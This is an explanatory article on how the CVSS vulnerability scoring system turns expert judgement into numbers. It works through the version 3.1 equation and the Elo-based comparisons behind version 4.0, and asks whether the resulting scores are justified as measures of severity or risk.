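# Expert judgement in cyber risk scores: how CVSS and similar systems turn opinion into numbers, and whether the numbers are justified

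## What a cyber risk score is and what would justify one

A cyber risk score is a number or grade that security teams use to decide which weaknesses in their computer systems to deal with first. The most common one comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), launched in 2005. It grades vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let someone break a security rule, for example by reading files without permission. Scores run from 0.0 to 10.0 and are grouped into fixed bands, with 0.1 to 3.9 rated low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. FIRST, an international forum of teams that respond to computer break-ins, owns the standard, and its volunteer CVSS Special Interest Group (CVSS SIG) maintains it.

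To produce a cyber risk score, someone reads about a flaw and answers a fixed list of questions by picking from ordered categories, such as "none", "low" and "high". A formula then converts the answers into a number. The score therefore starts as opinion, usually expert opinion, rather than an instrument reading, and people in the field disagree about what can be learned from it.

### Why organisations rank vulnerabilities

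Organisations rank vulnerabilities because they cannot fix them all, even those known to be dangerous. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already used in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV). CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the more than 13,000 organisations that the telecoms company Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

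The number of new vulnerabilities recorded in a year has more than doubled since 2025. A public catalogue gives each known vulnerability an identifier and an entry, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching code with AI tools.

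Attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, according to VulnCheck, which finds the share stable. A team doesn't know in advance which flaws those will be, so it needs a way to rank the list.

### From discovery to patch

In an invented example, a researcher testing a file-sharing server finds that a specially written web request can run any command on the server without a password. The researcher makes the first judgement, that this is a security flaw and not an ordinary bug, and reports it.

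The report goes to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), a body that issues CVE entries and is often the product's vendor. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose remit fits best gets the first chance to issue an entry. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to act. MITRE, the non-profit corporation that maintains the CVE catalogue, runs a CNA of last resort for vendors that are not CNAs. It accepts a request from the discoverer if the vendor will not make one or cannot be reached.

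The CNA judges whether a vulnerability exists and whether the report describes one or several. The invented server is an easy case. Insecure default settings are harder, and the CVE Program expects them to cause disputes. Under the "CNA Judgment" section of the program's rules, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should issue the entry anyway so that people can discuss the problem. Other CNAs should normally accept a vendor's finding that its own product has a vulnerability. A vendor that is also a CNA rules first on flaws in its own product, though anyone may dispute the result.

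Practice varies a good deal. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) points out that the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, issues entries knowing that some are not real vulnerabilities, on the grounds that "any bug could be a security bug". That team was the third-largest source of entries in 2025. The figure of 100,000 is therefore a count of judgements, made under a rule that favours inclusion.

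The CNA may then supply a score. If it does not, staff at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, may score the entries they consider important enough. They use only public information, and a second experienced team member checks the result, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. Since April 2026, NIST has no longer routinely added its own score where the CNA has given one (NIST, 2026).

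The scorer answers a set of questions, which CVSS calls metrics, such as whether the attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs an account or a click from a user, and how badly it would damage the secrecy of data, the correctness of data and the working of the system. The full list of answers is called the vector. For the invented server, a scorer would probably choose a network attack of low complexity that needs no account and no click, affects only the vulnerable system and does high damage to all three. The CVSS version 3.1 formula converts that vector to a score of 9.8, which is rated critical.

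The last judgement belongs to the organisation that runs the server. Many teams have simply worked through the critical scores. US federal civilian agencies must instead follow CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued in June, which sets deadlines by four questions:

- Is the vulnerable machine open to the public internet?
- Is the vulnerability in KEV?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
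- Does a successful attack give partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE entry, and the agency answers the first itself. The CVSS score is not an input.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the sixteen possible combinations in a table. CERT/CC is a coordination centre for vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, and SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a method that produces an action instead of a number. Suppose CISA judges that attackers can automate the attack on the file-sharing server and that it gives them total control. The flaw's score is 9.8 in every case, but the deadline for fixing it varies. If the flaw is not in KEV, an agency has 3 days to fix a server that faces the internet and 60 days to fix one that does not. Once the flaw enters KEV, the agency has 3 days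 to fix either server and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

### Severity and risk

That gap between 3 days and 60 reflects the difference between severity and risk. Severity is how bad someone judges a vulnerability to be, apart from how likely an attack is. Risk is the chance of harm combined with its size, for a given organisation over a given period. If one company faces a 20% chance this year of losing $500,000 through the file-sharing flaw, its expected loss is $100,000. If another runs the same software on an isolated test machine, the flaw is equally severe, but with a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000, the company's expected loss is $10.

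People usually quote the Base score, which the formula computes without any information about current attacks or the user's own systems. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide*, Base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". CVSS also has metrics for threats and for the user's environment, but leaves users to fill them in. If they leave them blank, version 4.0 uses worst-case values. FIRST considers a score that draws on all three groups of metrics much closer to risk, though it is still neither a probability nor a sum of money.

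Many people use the Base score as a risk score anyway. Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat complained in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* that regulators and auditors take the NVD's number as a blanket score and tell organisations to fix everything above some level. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC objected to the same habit in 2018. This misuse does not show that the score is a bad measure of severity, but defending CVSS as a severity score leaves much of its actual use undefended.

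### What kind of number

How much a number can tell anyone depends on its scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard distinctions in 1946.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second, and the runner-up may have beaten third place by an hour. Since the numbers show only the order, the places could be labelled 1, 2, 10 instead of 1, 2, 3 without losing any information. But relabelling can change how averages compare. With the original labels, two second places average 2, and so do a first and a third. With the new labels, two second places still average 2, but a first and a third average 5.5.

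Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, so differences and averages are meaningful. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Weight is a ratio scale, where zero means no weight at all, so four kilograms is twice as heavy as two.

CVSS answers such as none, low and high appear to be ordinal. The resulting score has a decimal point, which can lead readers to treat 8.0 as twice 4.0, or the step from 8.8 to 9.8 as equal to the step from 4.0 to 5.0. Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, who helped create CVSS, told CyberScoop that any conversion from qualitative values to numbers will always be imperfect. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle how imperfect the CVSS conversion is, or whether the scores measure anything beyond order.

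### Four ways to check a score

Reliability is the degree to which different scorers, or the same scorer at different times, give the same result. Wunder and colleagues had 59 CVSS users score the same vulnerabilities twice, nine months apart. Of these users, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time.

Validity is the degree to which a score tracks what people say it measures. Suppose a team looks back at 1,000 vulnerabilities with critical scores and finds that attackers used 14. That is 1.4%, the same share that VulnCheck reports for CVE entries in general. The critical label would therefore have been worthless as a guide to attacks, even if every scorer had agreed on it. If attackers had used 140, the label would have been useful. Either result would be little evidence of whether the score tracks how much damage an attack could do.

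Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so it applies only to forecasts that state probabilities. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 vulnerabilities a 10% chance of attack, attackers should end up using about 20 of them. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. In February 2026, FIRST predicted 59,427 new CVE entries for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). VulnCheck's November count, with seven weeks left in the year, was far above the central estimate but still inside the interval. Even a final count outside the interval would be weak evidence of poor calibration, because about one in ten calibrated 90% intervals should miss.

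All this requires ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. Nobody keeps even an imperfect record of the true values for severity. Records of attacks do exist, but they are patchy. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, while VulnCheck's own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. The longer period explains some of that tenfold gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences in what each organisation can see and what it counts.

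### What a score could be knowledge of

Asking whether CVSS scores are justified has no clear answer until someone specifies what a 9.8 is supposed to tell its reader.

A cyber risk score could be a measure of what experts think. Like the result of an opinion poll, it would then be justified if the right people answered, they would answer much the same way again, and the method of combining their answers did not distort them. Attack records are not needed to justify a score of this kind, because it can report the experts' consensus accurately even if that consensus is wrong.

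A score could express experts' knowledge of how likely an attack is. In that case, agreement among experts is much weaker evidence that the score is right, because they may all share the same error. The score needs to be a probability over a definite period, so that someone can test its calibration against a record of attacks. A CVSS score of 9.8 on its own can't be tested this way, because it doesn't imply a particular frequency of attacks or any other event.

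A score could also represent how much harm will follow, which requires the most information. It would have to combine the chance of an attack with the size of the loss, measured on a ratio scale such as money or hours of lost service. Both depend on the organisation, so a single public number that is the same for everyone cannot represent expected harm without a good deal of local information.

There are four main views of the matter:

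- Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC hold that the arithmetic is unjustified, because nobody has given an empirical or theoretical reason for turning these ordered categories into numbers by this formula.
- The CVSS SIG holds that the score is a sound record of expert opinion, above all in version 4.0, which it built from experts' comparisons of vulnerabilities.
- Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, who wrote *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), hold that experts should state their judgement as probabilities and have those probabilities tested against events.
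- Jay Jacobs, Romanosky and the other developers of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability of attack in the next 30 days, hold that scores should be learned from recorded attacks.

Romanosky helped build both CVSS and EPSS, which need not be a contradiction. He told CyberScoop that CVSS may be a good way to list a vulnerability's features and put a number on its severity, but that it was not a good measure of exploitation. The second and fourth views conflict only when someone presents a severity score as a forecast of attacks. The first view is harder to reconcile with the second, because it denies that the formula's numbers are justified even as a measure of severity.

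## How CVSS 3.1 turns eight judgements into one number

The file-sharing server's score of 9.8 comes from an equation with about two dozen fixed numbers. The 0 to 10 scale dates from the first version of CVSS, and part of the equation's structure comes from the second.

### From an advisory council to version 3.1

In July 2003 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, commissioned a common scoring system for vulnerabilities. Cisco, Symantec, CERT/CC and others each had their own system, based on different questions. A study group of sixteen people, including Romanosky and Allor, designed the new one. Most of the group worked for technology companies.

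NIAC's *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) contains the first CVSS formula. It multiplies 10 by weights for how hard the flaw is to reach and exploit, and then by a weighted average of three kinds of damage. NIAC lists the weights in an appendix but doesn't explain where they came from. It also wrote that the final score "represents the overall risk of a given vulnerability", a reading FIRST now warns against. According to Cisco, the Department of Homeland Security published the system on its website on 23 February 2005. FIRST took over its development the same year.

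Users soon found faults in CVSS version 1. It normally gave a score of 3.3 to a flaw that let anyone on the internet read every file on a server but not change or delete anything, because total loss of secrecy counted for only a third of the possible damage. Steven Christey of MITRE pointed out that a flaw that did total damage of one kind could be serious and still score as low as 2.3.

*CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) describes the repair fairly fully. SIG members first wrote ordering rules in words, such as one that ranked total damage of any one kind above partial damage of two kinds. NIST supplied statisticians to review the formulas, and one of them, James Yen, worked from a list of target scores for all 27 combinations of damage. He found weights "by trial and error" that produced scores close to the targets, such as 6.87 for a target of 7 and 2.86 for a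 target of 3.

The Base equation went through eight drafts, and the last one broke some of the agreed rules. SIG members had apparently agreed that losing secrecy or correctness of data was somewhat worse than losing service, yet every draft gave the three equal weight. They had also agreed that the attacker's location should matter much less than the complexity of the attack. In the last draft, requiring local rather than network access cut a flaw's exploitability points by 60%, while high complexity cut them by only 51%. The history gives no reason for either departure from the rules.

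The read-only flaw scored 3.3 in 2005, 7.8 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3.1. Most of the change came from experts deciding that the old number looked wrong.

Scarfone and Mell (2009) scored a large set of recent vulnerabilities under CVSS versions 1 and 2. They concluded that version 2 had met its goals, but that some of its changes complicated scoring while barely affecting the results. FIRST released version 3.0, with a new equation, in 2015. Version 3.1, released in 2019, clarified the text and kept the same Base equation.

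### The eight questions and their weights

FIRST asks scorers to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. Scorers then answer eight questions. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* attaches these numbers to the answers:

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
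| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if scope changes, Low 0.68 and High 0.5) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed, with no weight of its own |
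| Confidentiality (C) | How much secrecy of data the attack destroys | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can stop the system working | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

"Adjacent" means the attacker must be on the same local network or within radio range, as with Bluetooth. "Local" covers an attacker who is already logged in to the machine or one who tricks a user into opening a malicious document.

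Scope records whether a flaw in one component does damage in another that has its own access rules. If a program running inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer, has a flaw that lets an attacker break out and read the rest of the machine, the scorer would choose Changed. That choice raises two of the privilege weights, switches to a different impact formula and adds 8% at the end.

The gaps between neighbouring weights are uneven. If the file-sharing server's flaw needed an attacker on the same local network, the score would fall from 9.8 to 8.8. Requiring local access would lower it to 8.4, and requiring physical access to 6.8. The order is easy to defend, since far more people can reach a machine over the internet than can touch it, but the sizes of the steps are harder to justify, and FIRST offers no separate argument for them.

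### The Base equation

The equation adds a score for damage to a score for ease of attack. Each abbreviation below stands for the weight of the chosen answer, except ISS, which stands for impact sub-score.

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact, if scope is unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
- Impact, if scope is changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
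- Base score, if Impact is zero or less = 0
- Base score, if scope is unchanged = Impact + Exploitability
- Base score, if scope is changed = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

The formula caps the total at 10 and then rounds it up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 while 4.00 stays at 4.0.

The ISS line has the same form as Yen's fit for version 2, with new weights. It matches the formula for the probability that at least one of three independent events happens, although FIRST does not present the weights as probabilities. Each further kind of damage counts for less. With scope unchanged, the first High rating adds 3.60 points, the second 1.58 and the third 0.70.

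The exploitability line multiplies its four weights, so the effect of one answer depends on the other three. If the attack needs a click from a user, the file-sharing flaw's score falls by about 1.05 points before rounding. The same requirement lowers the score by less than 0.05 if the attack is also complex and requires both physical access and an administrator's account. Critics of CVSS object to this multiplication because it treats weights assigned to ordered categories as true quantities.

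The term raised to the 15th power usually has almost no effect, because a number below 1 shrinks quickly when repeatedly multiplied by itself. When all three kinds of damage are High, the term takes 0.61 points off Impact. When two are High and the third is None, it takes off 0.09, and for milder damage the effect is negligible. Its purpose may have been to stop too many of the worst scope-changing flaws from scoring 10.0, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) notes that the specification explains neither this term nor the values of the other constants.

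The eight questions allow 2,592 different vectors, but the scale has only 101 values, from 0.0 to 10.0, and some of those never occur. For example, the lowest score above zero is 1.6, which leaves much of the "low" band empty.

### Three scores worked by hand

The standard shorthand gives each metric's abbreviation, then a letter for the answer. The file-sharing server's vector has AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N for ease of attack, S:U for scope and C:H/I:H/A:H for damage.

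- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.915
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Total = 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8

Suppose the attack works only if a user clicks a link, so that UI:N becomes UI:R. Impact stays at 5.873. The user interaction value in the exploitability line falls from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers Exploitability to 2.835. The total is 8.708, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8, whereas ordinary rounding would give 8.7.

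That single answer moves the flaw from critical to high. Requiring an ordinary user account or access to the local network would also produce 8.8, because each of the three changes replaces a 0.85 with a 0.62. Someone who sees only the 8.8 can't tell which of these obstacles the attacker faces. FIRST therefore requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it.

The remaining example is cross-site scripting, a common website flaw that lets an attacker insert code into a page that runs in a visitor's browser. A typical vector has AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R for ease of attack, S:C for scope and C:L/I:L/A:N for damage. Scope is rated "changed" because the flaw is in the website but the damage is in the browser.

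- ISS = 1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.3916
- Impact = 7.52 × 0.3626 − 3.25 × 0.3716¹⁵ = 2.727
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835
- Total = 1.08 × (2.727 + 2.835) = 6.007, which rounds up to 6.1

The 15th-power term contributes about a millionth of a point here. Rounding up contributes almost a tenth.

Reid and colleagues record that, under version 1, cross-site scripting was a large source of disagreement between organisations, because some analysts scored the damage to the website and others the damage to the visitor. For version 2, the SIG told everyone to score the website, usually as partial damage to integrity and nothing else, which gives 4.3 when complexity is medium and no login is needed. Version 3 introduced Scope so that scorers could count harm outside the flawed component, and the score rose to 6.1. Both scores follow correctly from their rules, and they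 differ mostly because of a decision about whose harm should count.

### How the SIG fitted the equation

The SIG made the equation in 2014 and 2015, without deriving it from a theory of attacks or from records of losses. Mell and colleagues, who included SIG members, describe the process.

SIG members chose a set of real vulnerabilities and wrote down the vector for each. They used their own knowledge to sort these vectors into five severity levels: Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High and Critical. This produced a partial lookup table, with severity levels for a small number of the 2,592 possible vectors.

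Each level also needed a range of scores. The SIG used the published bands, so a vector labelled High should score between 7.0 and 8.9. There were five levels but only four bands above zero, so the SIG let the mathematicians it had hired place each MedLow vector in the low or medium band, and each MedHigh vector in the medium or high band, according to which fitted better. FIRST names the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte & Touche as its partner in adjusting the formula, and mentions only four severity groups. The five-level account is more detailed and explains how five levels fit into four groups.

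The mathematicians then looked for an equation that would put every sorted vector in its band. They hoped that an equation that worked for the sorted vectors would also give sensible scores to the rest. SIG members checked the scores for some of the unsorted vectors and were satisfied.

This is a reasonable way to extend expert opinion from a few cases to many. Constants such as 8.22 look odd because the mathematicians were free to pick any values that reproduced the labels, so the constants need not correspond to anything in a computer system. The drawback is that the labels are too coarse to determine exact scores. Suppose the SIG labelled two vectors High, and the equation scores them at 7.1 and 8.8. An equation that gave both 8.0 would have matched the labels equally well. Even when the order of two flaws is obvious, because one is worse in one respect and no better in any other, the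 labels don't determine how far apart the scores should be.

### What the acceptable deviation measures

None of the equations the mathematicians tried put every sorted vector in its band. Changing a weight to fix one vector pushed others out of their bands, sometimes further than the first had been. The SIG therefore accepted that some vectors would score outside their bands, and the specification gives an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5.

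The deviation for one sorted vector is the distance between its score from the equation and the nearest score in its assigned band. The High band ends at 8.9, so a vector labelled High that scores 9.3 has a deviation of 0.4. One that scores 7.1 is inside the band and has a deviation of zero. The acceptable deviation is the largest deviation among all the sorted vectors.

It is not quite clear whether 0.5 was a limit agreed in advance or a measured result. FIRST writes that the SIG chose the value by consensus, as it had for version 2, which suggests a limit. Mell and colleagues describe it as a measurement of the largest deviation. FIRST's example allows a High vector to score from 6.6 to 9.3, only 0.4 beyond the band at either end, so "within 0.5" presumably means less than 0.5.

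On either reading, it would be a mistake to write the file-sharing server's score as 9.8 plus or minus 0.5. An error bar describes how far a measurement may be from the true value, but the acceptable deviation is measured from a band that experts chose. A vector that they placed in the High band has a deviation of zero whether it scores 7.0 or 8.9. The acceptable deviation also covers only the vectors that the SIG sorted by hand, and FIRST gives no comparable limit for the others.

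It also doesn't allow for mistakes or disagreements in filling in the vector. If two analysts disagree about whether the file-sharing attack needs a user to click something, their scores differ by 1.0, twice the acceptable deviation, even though the equation worked as intended for both.

### Where judgement enters

Expert judgement enters the 9.8 at three points, and different people may be responsible for each.

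Someone at a CNA or the NVD chooses the categories for each new vulnerability. FIRST's definitions guide the choice but leave room for judgement. Confidentiality is High if the attacker gets everything, or only some restricted information whose disclosure does direct and serious harm, such as an administrator's password. The scorer has to decide what counts as serious. For a flaw that only leaks data and is as easy to attack as the file-sharing server, High gives a score of 7.5 and Low gives 5.3. Publishing the vector lets other people see this judgement and dispute it.

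SIG members sorted the training examples before version 3.0 came out, and their opinions now affect every score the equation produces. An analyst who thinks the SIG rated network attacks too severely can't correct for this without misreporting the vector. The specification for version 3.1 thanks 33 SIG members, more than half of them from companies that make software or equipment, but does not identify who sorted the examples.

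The SIG also set the boundaries between severity levels, and the mathematicians used them as targets when fitting the weights. If the SIG had started the critical band at 8.5, the mathematicians would have needed to bring Critical vectors only up to 8.5, and the weights might well have been different. A company that fixes every flaw scored 9.0 or above is relying on the SIG's choice of boundary as well as on the analyst's answers. It would fix the file-sharing flaw, which scores 9.8, but could leave the version that needs a click.

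FIRST has published the equation, the weights and the boundaries, but not the list of sorted vulnerabilities with their vectors and severity labels. The specification also omits how many vulnerabilities there were, how members settled disagreements, and which vectors missed their bands. Without that information, nobody outside the SIG can repeat the fit, check the figure of 0.5, or find out whether an expert sorted the file-sharing server's vector or its score was extrapolated. When Mell and colleagues later tested the equation, they collected new judgements from SIG members.

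## How CVSS 4.0 builds its scores from expert comparisons

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 on 1 November 2023 without a Base equation. The CVSS Special Interest Group (SIG) asked experts to compare pairs of vulnerability groups, used a chess-rating algorithm to turn their answers into a ranking, and spread the ranking across the 0 to 10 scale. To score a vulnerability, a calculator looks up its group's score in a table and adjusts it slightly.

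The SIG also changed the questions, increasing the number of Base questions from eight to eleven. As FIRST explains, version 3.1 gave the same penalty for obstacles of very different difficulty, so version 4.0 splits attack complexity in two. Attack Complexity now covers defences the attacker must defeat, while Attack Requirements covers conditions that must hold for the attack to work, such as the right timing in a race condition. User Interaction separates passive involvement, such as viewing a page, from active steps, such as clicking past a security warning. Version 4.0 also drops Scope and has scorers rate damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems separately.

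### Sorting 15 million vectors into 270 sets

With the threat and environment metrics included, the possible answers multiply to 15,116,544 vectors. The SIG had 101 scores to give out and only as much expert time as volunteers would offer, so its first step was to group the vectors. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, sets out the rules:

| What the rule considers | Levels | Most severe level |
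|---|---|---|
| Attacker's location, account needed, user interaction | 3 | Network attack, no account, no interaction |
| Attack complexity and requirements | 2 | Low complexity, no special conditions |
| Damage to the vulnerable system, and how much its owner depends on what is damaged | 5 | High damage to both secrecy and correctness of data, with high dependence |
| Damage to other systems | 3 | Danger to human safety |
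| Evidence of exploitation | 3 | Reported attacks |

Multiplying the levels gives 270 sets, which FIRST calls MacroVectors.

These rules involve much judgement. An internet attack that needs an administrator's account and a user's active help is put in the same access level as an attack from the local network that needs neither. A flaw that does high damage to both secrecy and correctness is in the top damage group whether or not the attacker can also stop the service. The grouping therefore gives loss of service less weight, which the version 2 equation did not.

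Experts compared vectors that stood for whole sets, so their answers could not show whether the vectors inside a set belonged together. Most published scores are Base scores, which leave the threat and environmental metrics at their defaults and so can fall in only 36 of the 270 ranked sets.

### Comparing the sets

The 270 sets form 36,315 possible pairs. An expert who sorts the list efficiently, using earlier answers to skip some comparisons, needs to judge roughly 2,200. FIRST considered it feasible to have experts compare every set with every other, but it does not report how many experts took part or how many pairs each judged.

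In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021), experts ranked 65 vectors from version 3.1. A program showed them a new vector beside one they had already placed, and their answer determined which placed vector it was compared with next. Each expert completed the ranking three times, taking 1.4 hours per session on average. At that pace, ranking 270 sets would take about eight hours.

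The experts also contradicted themselves, with two rankings by the same person conflicting on an average of 10.58% of relationships. Any method that relies on such comparisons has to produce an order from inconsistent answers, as well as deal with disagreement between people.

### Elo ratings for severity

For this the SIG chose Elo, the rating system that chess organisations use to rank players from their results. Each set of vectors is a player, and it wins a match when an expert calls it the more severe of two. FIRST names the algorithm without printing a formula. In the standard form, if set A has D more points than set B, the predicted probability that an expert will call A more severe is:

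P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If two sets have equal points, the probability is 50%. A 100-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.562), or about 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. The points therefore describe how experts are likely to vote. Adding 1,000 points to every set would change none of the predictions, so a set with twice as many points as another is not twice as severe.

The algorithm finds the points by correcting its predictions after each comparison. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the probability of winning that the algorithm had given the winner and K is a setting that controls the step size. Suppose two sets, A and B, start at 1,500 points and K is 32. If an expert calls A more severe, A rises to 1,516 and B falls to 1,484. If the next expert prefers B, B gains about 17.5 points, because the algorithm had given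 it slightly less than an even chance, and finishes roughly 3 points ahead.

Each set has won once, but B leads because its win came later. This makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games are better evidence of current strength. But the severity of a fixed set of vectors does not change between two experts' answers. A small K or repeated runs in random order would reduce the problem. FIRST acknowledges that its settings matter but does not give them. It reports that SIG members' feedback led to similar values, and takes this as a sign that the ranking is stable. That is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend much on the settings, but not that another group of experts would have produced the same ranking.

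### Fitting the ranking to the old scale

The SIG wanted version 4.0 to keep the familiar bands, so FIRST asked the group's more than 30 members to mark the three boundaries in the ranking between low, medium, high and critical. Five members replied, and the SIG averaged their choices.

With so few replies, one person's view can strongly affect the result. Suppose the five had put the critical boundary after 38, 40, 43, 45 and 49 sets. The average would be 43, the number of sets that ended up in the critical band. If the last member had said 59 instead, the average would have been 45 and two more sets would have become critical. FIRST has not published the actual choices, so we can't tell how closely the five agreed.

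The SIG then had to fit the sets in each band into that band's scores. It used hierarchical clustering, a procedure that repeatedly merges the groups with the closest Elo points. Debian's *constants4.py*, a file from a Python version of the calculator, lists the score of every set, and counting them shows how uneven the fit is:

| Band | Available scores | Sets | Average sets per score |
|---|---|---|---|
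| Critical (9.0 to 10.0) | 11 | 43 | 3.9 |
| High (7.0 to 8.9) | 20 | 85 | 4.3 |
| Medium (4.0 to 6.9) | 30 | 87 | 2.9 |
| Low (0.1 to 3.9) | 39 | 55 | 1.4 |

Nine sets share a score of 9.2 and another nine share 9.5. Clustering keeps sets with similar points together, but the final scores do not preserve the sizes of the gaps between them. Two critical sets could easily share a score even if they are 40 points apart, a gap at which experts would pick the higher one about 56% of the time. Sets only 5 points apart could fall on either side of the boundary and get different labels, even though experts would be almost equally likely to pick either one.

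In the published table, the score for the attack on the file-sharing server falls only from 9.3 to 9.2 if the attacker must also win a race condition. The same extra condition cuts the score of a milder network flaw, one that needs an ordinary account and does limited damage of all three kinds, from 5.3 to 2.3.

Part of that difference comes from the experts' ranking, but the scale exaggerates it. The first change moves a flaw down the ranking by at most 13 places and lowers its score by 0.1 points, while the second moves it down at least 49 places and lowers its score by 3.0. Under version 3.1, choosing high attack complexity would have lowered these flaws' scores by 1.7 and 1.3 points respectively. Since FIRST does not appear to have released the Elo points, outsiders can't work out how large a difference the experts saw.

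CERT/CC avoids the problem in its own software model of version 4.0 by using the sets as a decision table that returns low, medium, high or critical, with no numerical score.

### Adjustments within a set

Thousands of vectors can share a set, and the SIG wanted any changed answer to move the score by at least 0.1. If a vector is milder than the most severe one in its set, the last step therefore subtracts a small amount from the set's score, based on how many single-step changes separate the two vectors.

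Suppose a user must click past a security warning before the attack on the file-sharing server can work. The vector then has AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:A for ease of attack, VC:H/VI:H/VA:H for damage to the server and SC:N/SI:N/SA:N for damage to other systems. The need for interaction moves the vulnerability from the top access level to the middle one. The lookup table gives this set, numbered 100200, a score of 8.7.

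- The set's comparable top vector needs only passive interaction, so this vector is one step milder.
- The access group has a depth of four steps, so the vector has gone 1/4 of the way down.
- The set one access level lower scores 7.0, a gap of 1.7, and 1/4 of 1.7 is 0.425.
- For complexity, damage to the server and evidence of exploitation, the vector is already at the top of its set, so each adds zero.
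- Damage to other systems is at its lowest level and has no lower set, so the calculation leaves it out.
- The average of the four remaining values is 0.425 / 4 = 0.106.
- The score is 8.7 − 0.106 = 8.594, which rounds to 8.6.

Calculator source code from FIRST and Red Hat (2023) follows the same steps and returns 8.6. Applying the method to other versions of the file-sharing flaw gives these Base scores:

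| Version of the flaw | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original flaw | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Attacker cannot stop the service | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Attacker must win a race condition | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| Attacker needs an ordinary account | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Attacker must be on the local network | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| User must click past a warning | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The second row shows that the SIG did not fully meet its aim. Changing the damage to availability from High to None lowers the score by only 0.02 points, which is lost in rounding. In its specification, FIRST promises a change in score only "where possible".

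The adjustment also brings back some of the arithmetic that critics disliked in version 3.1. It treats every step between neighbouring answers as equal, so moving from network to local-network access counts the same as moving from local to physical access. No expert comparison supports that assumption, but it usually affects the score by only tenths of a point, whereas the weights in version 3.1 determined the whole score.

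### Better evidence, most of it unpublished

Comparisons are a better starting point than weights chosen to make an equation fit, because an expert can sensibly say which of two flaws is worse. The SIG asked experts about sets covering the whole range of vectors, instead of having them sort a sample and using an equation to score the rest. FIRST has described all six steps and published the grouping rules and the lookup table, so anyone can find where the scale gives odd results.

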